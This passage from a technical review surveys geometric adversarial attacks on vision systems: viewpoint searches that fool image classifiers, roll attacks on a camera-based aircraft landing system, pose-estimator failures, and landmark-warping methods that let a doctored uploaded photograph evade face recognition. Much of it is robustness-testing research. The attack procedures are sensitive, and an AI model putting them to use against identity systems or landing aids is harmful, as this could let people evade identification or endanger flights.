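| What changed | Share of random values that fooled the network | Smallest fooling change found |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
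| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

With 100 random angles spread over a full circle, neighbouring values lie 3.6 degrees apart on average, so the true smallest rotations are probably a little smaller than those reported. But the starting poses came from the random search, and the network may have barely recognised some of them. The table therefore doesn't show that tipping a bus by 8 degrees from its normal front view is enough to fool the network.

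### Random search against gradients

Alcorn and colleagues also tried to make Inception-v3 give a particular wrong label. For each object, they chose the 50 wrong labels that random search had produced most often. All three methods in the table started from the best of 300 random poses and ran for 100 steps.

| Method | Reached the chosen label | Median confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
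| Gradient from nudging each parameter | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradient from a smoothed renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

Alcorn and colleagues estimated the gradient by rendering the object twice for each parameter, with the value slightly raised and slightly lowered, and dividing the difference in loss by the size of the change. This worked well, although gradient ascent had done badly in Engstrom and colleagues' test on rotations and shifts. The starting point probably matters, since Engstrom and colleagues started from a single random guess and Alcorn and colleagues started from the best of 300.

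The comparison also favours nudging because it uses more renderings than random search. Alcorn and colleagues represent each angle by its sine and cosine, which makes nine parameters, so nudging needs 18 renderings per step, or 1,800 over 100 steps. Random search needs one per step and might close much of the gap if given the same number of renderings. The smoothed renderer gave noisy gradients, but it also drew the objects slightly differently, so its 32% isn't directly comparable.

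### Transfer and training

Poses that fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence also fooled two other ImageNet networks, AlexNet 99.9% of the time and ResNet-50 99.4%. These figures are weaker evidence of transfer than they look, because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses anyway.

In a more informative test, Alcorn and colleagues ran YOLOv3, a detector that draws boxes around objects and names them, on the 13 objects it recognised well from ordinary angles. It correctly identified the object in 81.03% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently recognised, but in only 24.50% of those that Inception-v3 had confidently got wrong. The latter figure varied greatly between objects, from 0.30% for the school bus to 69.85% for a pair of jeans. The two systems find many of the same poses difficult, even though they learned from different photographs.

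Adding the fooling poses to AlexNet's training data cut its error on random poses of the 30 objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, the error fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned what those 30 objects look like from all sides, which did little to help it recognize a different bus. Thirty shapes are very few, so the experiment doesn't show that training on many more would fail.

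### What renderings leave uncertain

A network may misclassify a rendered bus because of its pose or because it looks artificial. Alcorn and colleagues tested this by matching renderings to 56 real photographs with the same pose and background, and Inception-v3 gave the same top answer for both images in 71.43% of pairs. They also collected 150 Internet photographs that the network had misclassified and recreated the poses in renderings. The network misclassified 98.3% of the renderings based on photographs with unusual poses. It recognised about 45% of those based on photographs that looked like ordinary ImageNet pictures, so some renderings were easier to classify than the photographs. The researchers then filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella, and found frames from odd angles that the network misclassified.

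These checks make it unlikely that poor graphics explain most of the failures. The plain grey background also differs from real scenes, where a road might help a network recognise a bus.

The 97% failure rate is harder to interpret because it depends on which poses are sampled. Alcorn and colleagues were as likely to sample an upside-down bus as an upright one, although upside-down buses appear far less often in front of real cameras. They also found that correct answers clustered at short distances, so some failures probably reflect how small the object was in the picture. They describe many of the fooling pictures as recognisable to people, but it is unclear what share of the 97% this covers.

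### ViewFool

To attack a real object, an attacker needs a 3D model of it. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, build one from about 100 photographs with a neural radiance field (NeRF). This is a small network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To draw a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera, samples points along it and adds up their colours:

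pixel = Σ (share of light that gets this far) × (opacity here) × (colour here)

If the ray meets thin haze with opacity 0.3 and then a surface with opacity 0.8, the haze contributes 30% of the pixel's colour and the surface contributes 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. Training adjusts the network until its pictures match the photographs. The network can then draw the object from angles that nobody photographed.

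Searching for the single worst viewpoint has two drawbacks. A person holding a camera can't reproduce it exactly, and it may work only because of a flaw in the NeRF. ViewFool therefore looks for a whole cloud of harmful viewpoints, described by a probability distribution p:

choose p to maximise (average loss over viewpoints drawn from p) + λ · H(p)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out the cloud is. Without this term, the best cloud would shrink to a single point, because the average loss can't exceed the maximum loss. For a bell curve, doubling the width adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the entropy. With λ = 0.01, doubling the cloud's width in one parameter therefore improves the objective if the average loss falls by less than about 0.007.

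The attack samples viewpoints from a distribution with a bell curve for each of the camera's six pose parameters, squeezed to stay within set limits. In each of 100 rounds, the program draws 50 viewpoints, renders them with a neural radiance field (NeRF), queries the classifier and adjusts the distribution's centre and widths to favour viewpoints with higher loss. Although a NeRF is differentiable, computing the exact gradient would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory for a 400-by-400 picture. Using queries avoids this and lets the attacker work without the classifier's weights. The method is slow, taking about 6.5 hours to train each NeRF and 4.5 hours to search it.

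Dong and colleagues first tested ViewFool on 100 synthetic objects. Both networks in the table were right on about 80% of ordinary views. The table gives the share of pictures each network got wrong.

| Network | λ | Viewpoints drawn from the cloud | Centre of the cloud, drawn by the NeRF | Centre of the cloud, original object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 92.01% | 96% | 87% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 88.79% | 98% | 91% |
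| ViT-B/16 | 0 | 85.02% | 91% | 77% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.01 | 82.14% | 92% | 88% |

Random viewpoints from the same range fooled ResNet-50 53.98% of the time and ViT-B/16 47.52%, so ViewFool's search made the attack much more successful. These random rates are far below the 97% found by Alcorn and colleagues, who used different objects and networks. ViewFool's camera also had much less freedom to move.

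The entropy term worked as intended. For ResNet-50, it raised the standard deviation of the yaw angles from about 5 to 22 degrees and made the attack more likely to carry over from the NeRF to the original object. That second benefit is clearer for ViT-B/16 (11 objects out of 100) than for ResNet-50 (four). Dong and colleagues ran the experiment only once.

A single bell curve can still miss harmful viewpoints that lie in several separate regions, so *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) replaces it when generating training views.

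### Real objects and ImageNet-V

Dong and colleagues then photographed eight real objects on white paper with a phone, ran the search against ResNet-50, and filmed each object from around the viewpoint it found. The network misclassified all 100 sampled frames for a school bus, a keyboard, a shoe and one warplane; 99% for a French loaf; 95% for a pineapple; and 81% for a second warplane. It misclassified none for an orange, which makes sense because an orange looks much the same from every side. Alcorn and colleagues likewise found that their network did far better on ball-like objects.

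Eight objects are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the test shows that these viewpoints work on real objects even when the camera is aimed only approximately. ViewFool also fooled the network on four objects filmed without white paper, including a street sign and a traffic light.

Running the search for every new classifier would take too long, so Dong and colleagues also published a fixed test, ImageNet-V. It contains 10,000 pictures, 100 of each synthetic object, from viewpoints that fool ResNet-50. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views. The best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a very large vision transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Adversarial training against noise didn't help much, which agrees with the earlier experiments on rotations.

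ImageNet-V uses viewpoints that ResNet-50 handles badly, but another network may have worse ones, so a score on ImageNet-V does not measure a network's worst case. The collection also has only rigid objects on white backgrounds, with no animals.

### Do people recognise these poses?

An unusual viewpoint counts as an attack only if the object is still recognisable. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), which examines nine widely used vision models, distinguishes uncommon viewpoints from accidental ones that hide the object's structure. A painting seen exactly edge-on is an accidental view, because the picture isn't visible and neither a person nor a network could say what it shows.

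In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and networks on the same pictures. They rendered 51 objects without a background, each upright and in one or two unusual poses, and offered two labels for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. Half of the 24 participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds. A flickering checkerboard followed immediately to interrupt further processing. Everyone then repeated the test without a time limit.

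| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

With enough time, people recognised the objects equally well in any pose, so the labels on these pictures are still correct. The classifiers scored only 17 points above guessing.

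The choice of pictures was partly unfair to the networks. Ollikka and colleagues selected 45 of the 96 unusual poses because another network, EfficientNet, had failed on them. On the other 51, which EfficientNet had recognised, the five classifiers averaged 80.0% and people still scored nearly 100%. Those 51 may favour the classifiers, since networks tend to fail on the same pictures. A smaller concern is that participants had glimpsed each picture before the unlimited test.

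The same EfficientNet had failed on only 14.5% of random poses in earlier work, compared with 97% for Inception-v3. EfficientNet learned from about 300 million photographs, and its test only rotated the objects, whereas Alcorn and colleagues' test of Inception-v3 also moved them far from the camera. Strange poses still cause errors in better networks, but far less often than 97% of the time.

### What the extra time does

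Participants took two seconds on average when they were free to take that long. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) cites older experiments in which the time people needed to recognise an object rose in proportion to its angle from upright. A standard classifier uses the same amount of computation on every picture. Possible explanations are that people pass information back and forth between brain areas before settling on an answer, gather evidence gradually, or move their eyes over the object's parts. The experiment can't show which is right.

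It does show that a hurried person isn't simply a classifier, despite the similar scores. Ollikka and colleagues compared which pictures each viewer got wrong, using the measure

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, two viewers agree on a picture if they are both right or both wrong. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pictures. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is 0.5. The classifiers agreed with each other significantly more than with people who had 40 milliseconds to look. All the classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people could tell from its overall shape that it wasn't one. Many people mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, but the classifiers recognised it from its surface pattern.

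A system that has to act quickly may be more fairly compared with a person who gets only a brief look. The classifiers seem less weak by that standard, though people still scored 88.4% after 150 milliseconds of viewing.

An attacker who can move a camera or place an object may be able to use these poses, but is unlikely to overturn a bus to fool a classifier. These searches are still useful as safety tests, because buses do overturn in accidents and a car's vision system then has to recognize them.

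### Models that combine images and language

Gemini's near-human score suggests that a vision-language model can recognize objects in unusual poses. Ollikka and colleagues caution that Gemini may have seen the objects during training, because the 3D models were available online. Its training data may also have contained more rotated objects. The AI models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

*AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024) is one of the few studies that search for the viewpoint that is worst for a vision-language model. It looks for harmful 3D changes using a CLIP-type model as a substitute for the target model, and the resulting pictures also misled GPT-4o. A second model scores how natural each picture looks, to keep the search from succeeding merely by producing bad images. The experimenters then reproduced the changes with real objects on video, which is better evidence than generated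 pictures alone.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tested whether models understand a change of viewpoint. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) shows models two views of an object. Twelve models averaged 87.8% accuracy at detecting whether the object had rotated, and the strongest were almost perfect. The models were much worse at estimating the angle and tended to default to a few standard values. Their internal representations held less information about fine differences in angle, and the models didn't fully use what was there.

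In *Lost in Space?* (2026), models had to say how the camera moved between two pictures. Most failed to infer that if an object appears to move left, the camera must have moved right. GPT-5 answered almost perfectly once the prompt stated this rule, which suggests that it was reasoning more from the text than from the pictures. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) finds a similar gap for flat images. Many models could read characters both upright and upside down but couldn't predict from the upright version how a character would look after a half-turn.

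As with RotBench, these failures concern geometry rather than recognition, so they don't show that viewpoint attacks succeed against current models.

A change of viewpoint can still disrupt other tasks. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) asks models to judge from a picture how far a task has progressed, given a visual demonstration. Most did substantially worse when the demonstration and the picture were taken from different angles, with the largest declines among small and medium-sized models. Robots controlled by such models can be even more fragile. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which camera changes reduced success rates from over 90% to below 30%.

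## Attacks on systems that estimate position and pose

If an attacker rotates a picture of a bus, the correct answer for an image classifier is still "bus". Other vision systems estimate pose or position. For example, a driver monitor estimates which way a head is facing, and a landing system estimates where the aircraft is. An attacker can also rotate the images these systems receive, but doing so may change the correct answer.

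Suppose a portrait shows a head facing the camera and leaning 10 degrees to the right. If an attacker rotates the picture another 20 degrees the same way, the correct answer becomes 30 degrees. An estimator that outputs 30 is right, and one that outputs 12 has missed most of the rotation. But if the tester forgets to update the label from 10, the first estimator appears to be wrong by 20 degrees and the second by only 2.

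The effect of a rotation on the correct answer depends on what the system estimates. When an aircraft rolls by 10 degrees, the runway's corners rotate by 10 degrees in the camera image and the correct bank angle changes by 10 degrees, but the aircraft's position stays the same.

### Moving the labels

Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, measured what fixed labels do to an attack. Their targets were segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, and object detectors. The attacks add noise of up to 10/255 per pixel value and move the image only to help the noise transfer to other networks, as in the perspective method described earlier. With T for the movement, f for the network, y for the label and J for the loss, the usual attack raises

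J(f(T(x)), y)

This works for classifiers, because a rotated cat is still a cat. In a street scene, however, y may record a car on the left. If T moves the car to the right, a network that correctly finds it there gets a high loss, and the gradient no longer shows how to make the network wrong. Liang and Pun's remedy is to move the label in the same way:

J(f(T(x)), T(y))

They tried this with four existing attacks. The table gives the average accuracy of nine segmentation networks and ten detectors after an attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Without an attack, the segmentation networks averaged 66.20% and the detectors averaged 40.15%.

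| Attack | Segmentation, fixed labels | Segmentation, moved labels | Detection, fixed labels | Detection, moved labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEM | 8.25% | 6.59% | 10.82% | 3.85% |
| SIA | 14.20% | 6.61% | 12.18% | 2.85% |
| BSR | 39.96% | 10.14% | 21.08% | 5.60% |
| I-C | 30.29% | 14.06% | 27.16% | 4.81% |

BSR cuts the picture into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them, so labels that stayed fixed were badly misplaced. With fixed labels, BSR left 38.62% accuracy even on the segmentation network whose weights it used. Moving the labels with the blocks cut that to 3.90%. DEM moves the picture only mildly and had less to gain from moving the labels on segmentation. I-C is usually the strongest of the four against classifiers, but it was the weakest here against segmentation networks once the labels moved, so results on classifiers are a poor guide to which movements help on other tasks.

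Fixed labels made these noise attacks look weak. In a test that rotates pictures to fool a pose estimator, fixed labels would make the attack look stronger than it is, because rotation changes the correct pose and the estimator's correct answers would count as errors.

### Landing by camera

Theau and Ducoffe, who work at Airbus and the French research institute IRT Saint-Exupéry, tested a system that locates a landing aircraft when satellite navigation or radio guidance is unavailable. It has three stages:

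1. A neural network, YOLOv8-Pose, proposes possible runways. Each proposal has a confidence score and the pixel positions of four corners.
2. The program keeps the proposal with the highest confidence, provided that it reaches 0.25.
3. A perspective-n-point (PnP) solver takes the corners' real-world coordinates from a map. It then looks for the aircraft position and orientation from which those corners would appear closest to the measured pixels.

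The solver has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, and the four corners give it eight measurements.

The pictures come from LARDv2, which *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes as a collection that covers busy airports with several runways and was made with virtual globes and flight simulators. A program that generates a synthetic picture can calculate exactly where the runway corners are, a practical advantage that Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) used for the original collection in *LARD*.

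The attack chooses a roll angle θ from a permitted range Θ. Theau and Ducoffe call the system robust on a picture if

max over θ in Θ of ‖p̂(θ) − p‖ ≤ 1,000 m

where p is the aircraft's true position and p̂(θ) is the system's estimate after the roll. The true position needs no correction, because rolling the camera doesn't move the aircraft.

### From pixels to metres

A small error in the corners can become a large error in distance. A camera with a focal length of f pixels shows a runway of width W at distance Z as

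w = f · W / Z

pixels wide. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 45-metre runway 3,000 metres away is 30 pixels wide. If the detector places the corners too close together and measures 22.5 pixels, the runway appears to be 2,000 × 45 / 22.5 = 4,000 metres away. An error of 7.5 pixels has moved the aircraft by a kilometre. Measuring 7.5 pixels too many does less harm, since 37.5 pixels corresponds to 2,400 metres.

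The error in estimated distance grows roughly with the square of the distance. Measuring the runway one pixel too narrow adds about 11 metres to the estimate at 1,000 metres, 103 metres at 3,000 and 429 metres at 6,000. The estimate of sideways position is much less sensitive. At 3,000 metres, shifting all the corners by one pixel moves it by only 1.5 metres.

A real solver also uses the runway's length and has to estimate orientation as well as position. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculated how errors spread through such a solver. They simulated a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with typical errors of one pixel in each corner coordinate. Their "protection level" is a bound that the position error should have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding, even if one corner has a large undetected error. If the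 bound is larger than the error the aircraft can tolerate, the crew or autopilot has to rely on other instruments.

At 2 kilometres, the bound on position along the approach path was more than 700 metres, while the bounds on sideways position and height were between 24 and 52 metres. Much of the uncertainty comes from orientation, because when a camera faces a runway almost head-on, flying forward and pitching the nose move the runway's corners in the image in nearly the same way. With orientation supplied by another instrument, the bound along the path fell below 140 metres. The system in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) also uses an extra instrument. It takes its height from a barometer because height estimates from the camera were less reliable.

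The solver can check whether the corners fit together, but if all four move to where they would appear from 4,000 metres, it finds a perfect fit at the wrong distance. With only four corners, Bruvik and colleagues' method can allow for one faulty corner at a time, and it assumes that corners fail independently. A roll that confuses the detector could displace all four together, which the method's error bound doesn't cover. At 1 kilometre, using 30 points along the runway instead of four reduced the bound along the path from over 400 metres to below 26.

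### What the roll search found

Theau and Ducoffe attacked 100 LARDv2 pictures with roll limits of ±2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 degrees. They associate rolls of up to 5 degrees with ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence, and 10 to 15 degrees with heavy turbulence. Airliners rarely bank more than 30 degrees. The survival rate is the share of pictures for which the error stays within 1,000 metres.

Of the three attacks compared, GeoRobust (the rectangle-dividing search described earlier) left the lowest survival rate at every roll limit. APGD, a gradient attack, did no better than random search. This matches Engstrom and colleagues' finding for classifiers.

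The system was more fragile close to the runway. Within about 2,600 metres, GeoRobust brought survival below 10% with a roll limit of around 15 degrees. At middle and long distances, this took a limit of around 30 degrees. Roughly nine pictures in ten therefore failed at some angle at the widest limit in the main test.

The width formula predicts the opposite, since a given pixel error matters less at close range. The detector may make larger pixel errors there, because the corners of a nearby runway lie further from the centre of the picture and so move further in a roll. The solver may also contribute, since PnP becomes sensitive to small errors in the corners at low altitudes, according to *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025). The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

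Changing the contrast as well made the attack stronger. With rolls of up to 30 degrees and contrast multiplied by 0.4 to 2.5, GeoRobust reduced survival to nearly zero. When rolls were limited to 10 degrees and the contrast multiplier to between 0.7 and 1.4, the median error under APGD levelled off at about 500 metres, while the median error under GeoRobust passed 1,000 metres within two seconds of computing per picture.

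Theau and Ducoffe plausibly blame APGD's poor results on local peaks in the error, but their comparison has a weakness. An ordinary PnP solver provides no gradient, so they gave APGD a differentiable substitute. On 1,000 unattacked pictures, the two solvers had similar median errors of 201 and 238 metres, but the substitute's mean error was 58.6% of the distance, so it must have gone badly wrong on some pictures. It probably did so where corners were poorly placed, which is what an attack tries to cause.

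### A wide threshold and a missing runway

An error limit of 1,000 metres is generous for a landing, at about five times the system's median error before any attack. On a standard 3-degree approach, an aircraft 1,000 metres further out should be 52 metres higher. A picture with an error of 900 metres still counts as a survivor, even if the whole error is sideways. A high survival rate would therefore be weak evidence that the aircraft could land safely.

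Theau and Ducoffe record an error of 5,000 metres when the detector misses the runway altogether, so the survival rate mixes missing estimates with wrong ones. Separate counts would have been more useful, because a wrong position is more dangerous than a missing one. A crew that knows the system has lost the runway can switch to another instrument.

The argument that GeoRobust will eventually approach the worst angle has a larger gap. It requires the position error to change continuously with the roll, so Theau and Ducoffe assume that the program always selects the same proposal. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways 1,500 metres apart, and the detector scores the correct one 0.62 and the other 0.60. If a small roll lowers the first score to 0.59, the program selects the wrong runway, and the estimated position jumps by about 1,500 metres. The assumption excludes this failure, although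 LARDv2 deliberately includes airports with several runways. Theau and Ducoffe recognise the problem and leave image shifts out of their framework because of it. The search can still find a switch between runways, but it isn't guaranteed to.

A missed runway breaks the same assumption because the recorded error jumps to 5,000 metres. The argument also requires the solver to behave smoothly. Theau and Ducoffe list points in a single plane among the arrangements that can cause problems, and the four corners of a runway nearly always lie in one plane.

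They also report that GeoRobust cut the remaining search area by over 80% within ten rounds. The search has only set the other regions aside for later rounds, and the worst angle may lie in one of them, so their description of these regions as mathematically safe is too strong.

These results matter even without an attacker, because turbulence can roll an aircraft. But a real system would receive a sequence of frames and could reject a sudden jump in position. It could also use the bank angle from the aircraft's other instruments to turn each picture upright before locating the runway. The experiment tests single pictures without that correction, so it shows a weakness in the vision system but doesn't measure how often a complete landing system would fail.

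### Bodies and heads

In *PoseExaminer*, Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille (2023) searched for failures in networks that reconstruct a person's body in three dimensions from one picture. They rendered artificial people, so they knew the correct position of every joint in any pose. They ran 320 searches, each starting from a different pose, to find poses where the average joint error exceeded 90 millimetres. When the person faced the camera, 75.3% to 97.5% of searches succeeded, depending on the network.

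The most robust of the four networks was PARE. The table shows what happened when the search could also rotate PARE's whole subject.

| Rotation allowed | Searches that found a failure | Average error in failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 151 mm |
| Turning left or right, up to 45° | 75.5% | 144 mm |
| Turning left or right, up to 180° | 90.4% | 176 mm |
| Tipping forwards or backwards, up to 45° | 93.2% | 178 mm |
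| Leaning sideways, up to 45° | 88.2% | 171 mm |
| Leaning sideways, up to 90° | 92.7% | 175 mm |

The search also bent the limbs, which explains the 74.2% without rotation. Only the increase above that figure can be due to rotation. Turning the body by up to 45 degrees added almost nothing, but leaning it sideways by the same amount added 14 points. A sideways lean is close to a rotation of the picture and hides no part of the body. PARE's training data probably included many people facing in different directions but few leaning over.

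Poor graphics are unlikely to be the main cause of the failures. When Liu and colleagues replaced people in real photographs with rendered people in the same poses, PARE's average error fell only from 82.0 to 79.6 millimetres.

Real falls cause similar errors in pose detection. *Improved 2D Keypoint Detection in Out-of-Balance and Fall Situations* (2021) tested detectors on video of skiers. One detector, DCPose, located over 90% of body points correctly in normal skiing but only 51% during falls, and it did very poorly on horizontal and upside-down bodies. Running the detector on rotated copies of each frame and combining the results with a model of body movement raised its accuracy during falls to 72%. Falling skiers also bend in unusual ways, so rotation may not explain the whole drop.

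Training on more rotated pictures may help, but it can reduce accuracy on upright people. *OpenPose* (2018) reports that it seemed to help with upside-down people but reduced overall accuracy on a standard test by about 5%.

There is less evidence on head-pose estimators. According to *Towards Robust and Unconstrained Full Range of Rotation Head Pose Estimation* (2023), most methods handle only roughly frontal heads, so a test that turns a head away from the camera may just confirm a known limit. *ReVA-HPE* (2026) reports a test closer to the runway case, in which random errors were added to the 68 facial landmarks that its system passes to a PnP solver. Small errors had little effect, while larger ones mainly distorted the estimated distance to the head, as expected from the width formula. A stricter test would search for the rotation of the portrait that causes the largest error, rotating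 the correct answer by the same angle each time.

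## Warping faces to defeat face recognition

Face recognition systems use facial landmarks, such as eye corners, to straighten a face before comparing it with another. An attacker who only tilts or shifts a portrait gains little, because the system undoes the change. But straightening can't undo a warp that moves the landmarks relative to one another, for example by stretching the nose.

### What alignment removes

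Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, describe the stages of a typical system:

1. A detector finds the face and draws a box around it.
2. Alignment software locates the landmarks and moves them to standard positions.
3. Some systems reduce other differences, for example by generating a frontal view of a turned head.
4. A neural network converts the face into an embedding.
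5. The system compares this embedding with that of another photograph.

Alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known recognition network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which is about two thirds fewer errors.

Deb, Mistry and Parthe (2023), in *AdvBiom*, use a common form of alignment. Their software finds five landmarks (the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth) and fits a similarity transformation, which combines a rotation, a shift and a change of size:

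x′ = a·x − b·y + t₁
y′ = b·x + a·y + t₂

The similarity transform used to align the face has four free numbers, two fewer than an affine map, because it must stretch the face equally in all directions. If an attacker rotates a portrait by 20 degrees, shifts it by 15 pixels and shrinks it by 10%, the landmarks move in the same way, and fitting the transform to them reverses the change. Only small resampling differences remain, provided the detector still finds the face.

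Alignment does not remove a local warp. Suppose the standard pixel positions are (−30, 0) and (30, 0) for the eyes, (0, 35) for the nose, and (−25, 70) and (25, 70) for the mouth, and a warp moves the nose down by 3 pixels. Alignment adjusts only four numbers, so it can't restore all ten coordinates. The best fit moves the whole face up by about 0.6 pixels, which leaves the nose 2.4 pixels too low and the other landmarks 0.6 pixels too high, so the nose is still 3 pixels further below the eyes than it was before the warp.

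Turning the head also changes the face's proportions in a way that rescaling the picture can't undo. At 45 degrees, eyes that were 60 pixels apart appear about 42 pixels apart, while the face keeps its height. Enlarging the picture until the eyes are 60 pixels apart again makes the face 41% taller.

### What the attacker wants and which photograph

Impersonating a particular person is usually harder than avoiding a match, because the attacker has to move the embedding towards one chosen face rather than in any direction away from their own. An attack by Deb and colleagues, which adds a noise pattern, evaded the recognition network ArcFace in 64.53% of comparisons but achieved impersonation in only 24.30%.

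It also matters whether the attacker can edit the photograph. Someone who uploads a picture for an identity document can move the nose in it by 3 pixels, whereas a traveller in front of a live camera can only do things like smile or turn away. In *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces*, Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2018) concentrate on uploaded pictures. They note that a live system has little time to examine a face, while the keeper of a photo database can inspect a submitted picture for as long as necessary. But if the picture gets through, the attacker may escape recognition for years.

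An attacker could also alter other people's enrolled photographs. Deb and colleagues give the example of Aadhaar, India's identity system, which holds about 1.35 billion faces. Tampering with its stored photographs could stop citizens from proving who they are and so cut them off from benefits or health care.

### Moving 68 landmarks

Dabouei and colleagues start with a standard detector, which finds 68 landmarks along the jaw, eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. Each landmark pᵢ gets a displacement fᵢ:

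pᵢ′ = pᵢ + fᵢ

The attacker therefore chooses 136 numbers. A flow field for a 160-by-160 picture would need 51,200.

A thin plate spline, the bending-sheet formula from the radar attack described earlier, spreads these movements to the rest of the picture. For a point p = (u, v), one coordinate of its destination is

g(p) = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + Σ wᵢ · rᵢ² ln rᵢ

where rᵢ is the distance from p to landmark i. A second formula of the same kind gives the other coordinate. The first three terms are an affine map, and the sum adds the bending. The program chooses the numbers so that every landmark lands exactly on its destination with the least total bending. With 68 landmarks, each formula has 71 numbers, and the program finds them by solving a set of linear equations.

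If the attacker shifts or rotates all the landmarks together, every weight wᵢ is zero and only the affine map remains. If only the nose landmarks move, the other landmarks stay fixed and the skin between them stretches. The spline extrapolates over the forehead and hair, which have no landmarks.

The attack, which Dabouei and colleagues call fast landmark manipulation (FLM), works as follows:

1. Start with all displacements at zero.
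2. Warp the face and compute the network's loss for the correct name. Subtract a penalty of 100 times the average squared displacement.
3. Compute how the result changes with each of the 136 landmark coordinates.
4. Move every coordinate by the same small step, in whichever direction raises the result. This uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, always warping the original picture.

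The penalty is fairly mild. Coordinates run from −1 to 1, so 4 pixels in a 160-pixel picture equal 0.05. If every landmark moves that far, the penalty is 100 × 0.05² = 0.25. At the end of a typical attack, the network gave the correct name a probability of 0.0072, a loss of about 4.9. The penalty approaches 4.9 only when landmarks move by about 17 pixels.

The attack needed only 2.8 steps on average. Dabouei and colleagues attribute this to the network's output changing almost linearly near the true landmark positions. They varied eight measurements, such as nose size and eye height, one at a time and found that the average probability of the correct name peaked near the true value. But a curve isn't linear at its peak, and an average can hide bumps in the curves for individual faces, so the small number of steps is better evidence than this experiment that the gradient is useful. It also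 suggests that a gradient search doesn't need thousands of directions to work, since 136 were enough here.

### Scaling and shifting whole features

Moving each landmark separately can distort a face badly, for example by bending one side of the mouth. Dabouei and colleagues therefore built a second version, GFLM, which divides the landmarks into five groups: jaw, left eye and eyebrow, right eye and eyebrow, nose, and mouth. It lets each group change only in size and position:

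p′ = α(p − p̄) + β

Here p̄ is the centre of the group, α is a scale and β is the new centre, with separate values for the horizontal and vertical directions. The attack computes the landmark displacements as before, then finds the scale and centre that fit them best.

Suppose three mouth landmarks lie at −10, 0 and 10 on a horizontal line, and the gradient steps would move them by −3, +1 and −1. The average movement is −1, so the mouth shifts left by 1. The best-fitting scale is

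α = ((−10)(−13) + (0)(1) + (10)(9)) / (100 + 0 + 100) = 1.1

The landmarks end up at −12, −1 and 10. The mouth is 10% wider and slightly to the left, but its parts keep their proportions. GFLM leaves out rotation, because a tilted mouth or nose looks unnatural, and it keeps the two eyes level and equal in size. It does not penalize displacement.

Dabouei and colleagues tested both versions on CASIA-WebFace, which contains more than 494,000 photographs of 10,575 people. The table shows how often each attack changed the network's answer when it could move only one part of the face and when it could move the whole face.

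| Part moved | FLM | GFLM |
|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows | 61.92% | 79.45% |
| Eyes | 55.59% | 83.06% |
| Nose | 82.50% | 89.37% |
| Mouth | 49.27% | 77.13% |
| Jaw | 12.54% | 49.26% |
| All | 99.86% | 99.96% |

The nose was the most vulnerable part, though it has only nine landmarks to the jaw's 17. With all parts available, FLM took 0.126 seconds per face and GFLM took 0.254. stAdv, which displaces each pixel separately, succeeded on 99.18% of faces and took 27.2 seconds per face. The difference in speed matters little for a single photograph, but training a network on warped faces requires making millions of them.

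Training the network on noise attacks reduced the success of the warps without stopping them:

| Training against | FGSM noise | stAdv | FLM | GFLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM noise | 19.12% | 36.96% | 54.79% | 62.03% |
| Noise from several networks | 16.27% | 33.80% | 53.59% | 61.84% |
| PGD noise | 18.95% | 39.15% | 55.65% | 67.43% |

Dabouei and colleagues think the warps do better because warped faces, unlike noisy ones, look like natural faces. That may be part of the reason, but the networks had also trained on noise and not on warps. GFLM's lead over FLM has a simpler explanation too, since GFLM has no limit on how far it can move landmarks.

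### Choosing a name or comparing two faces

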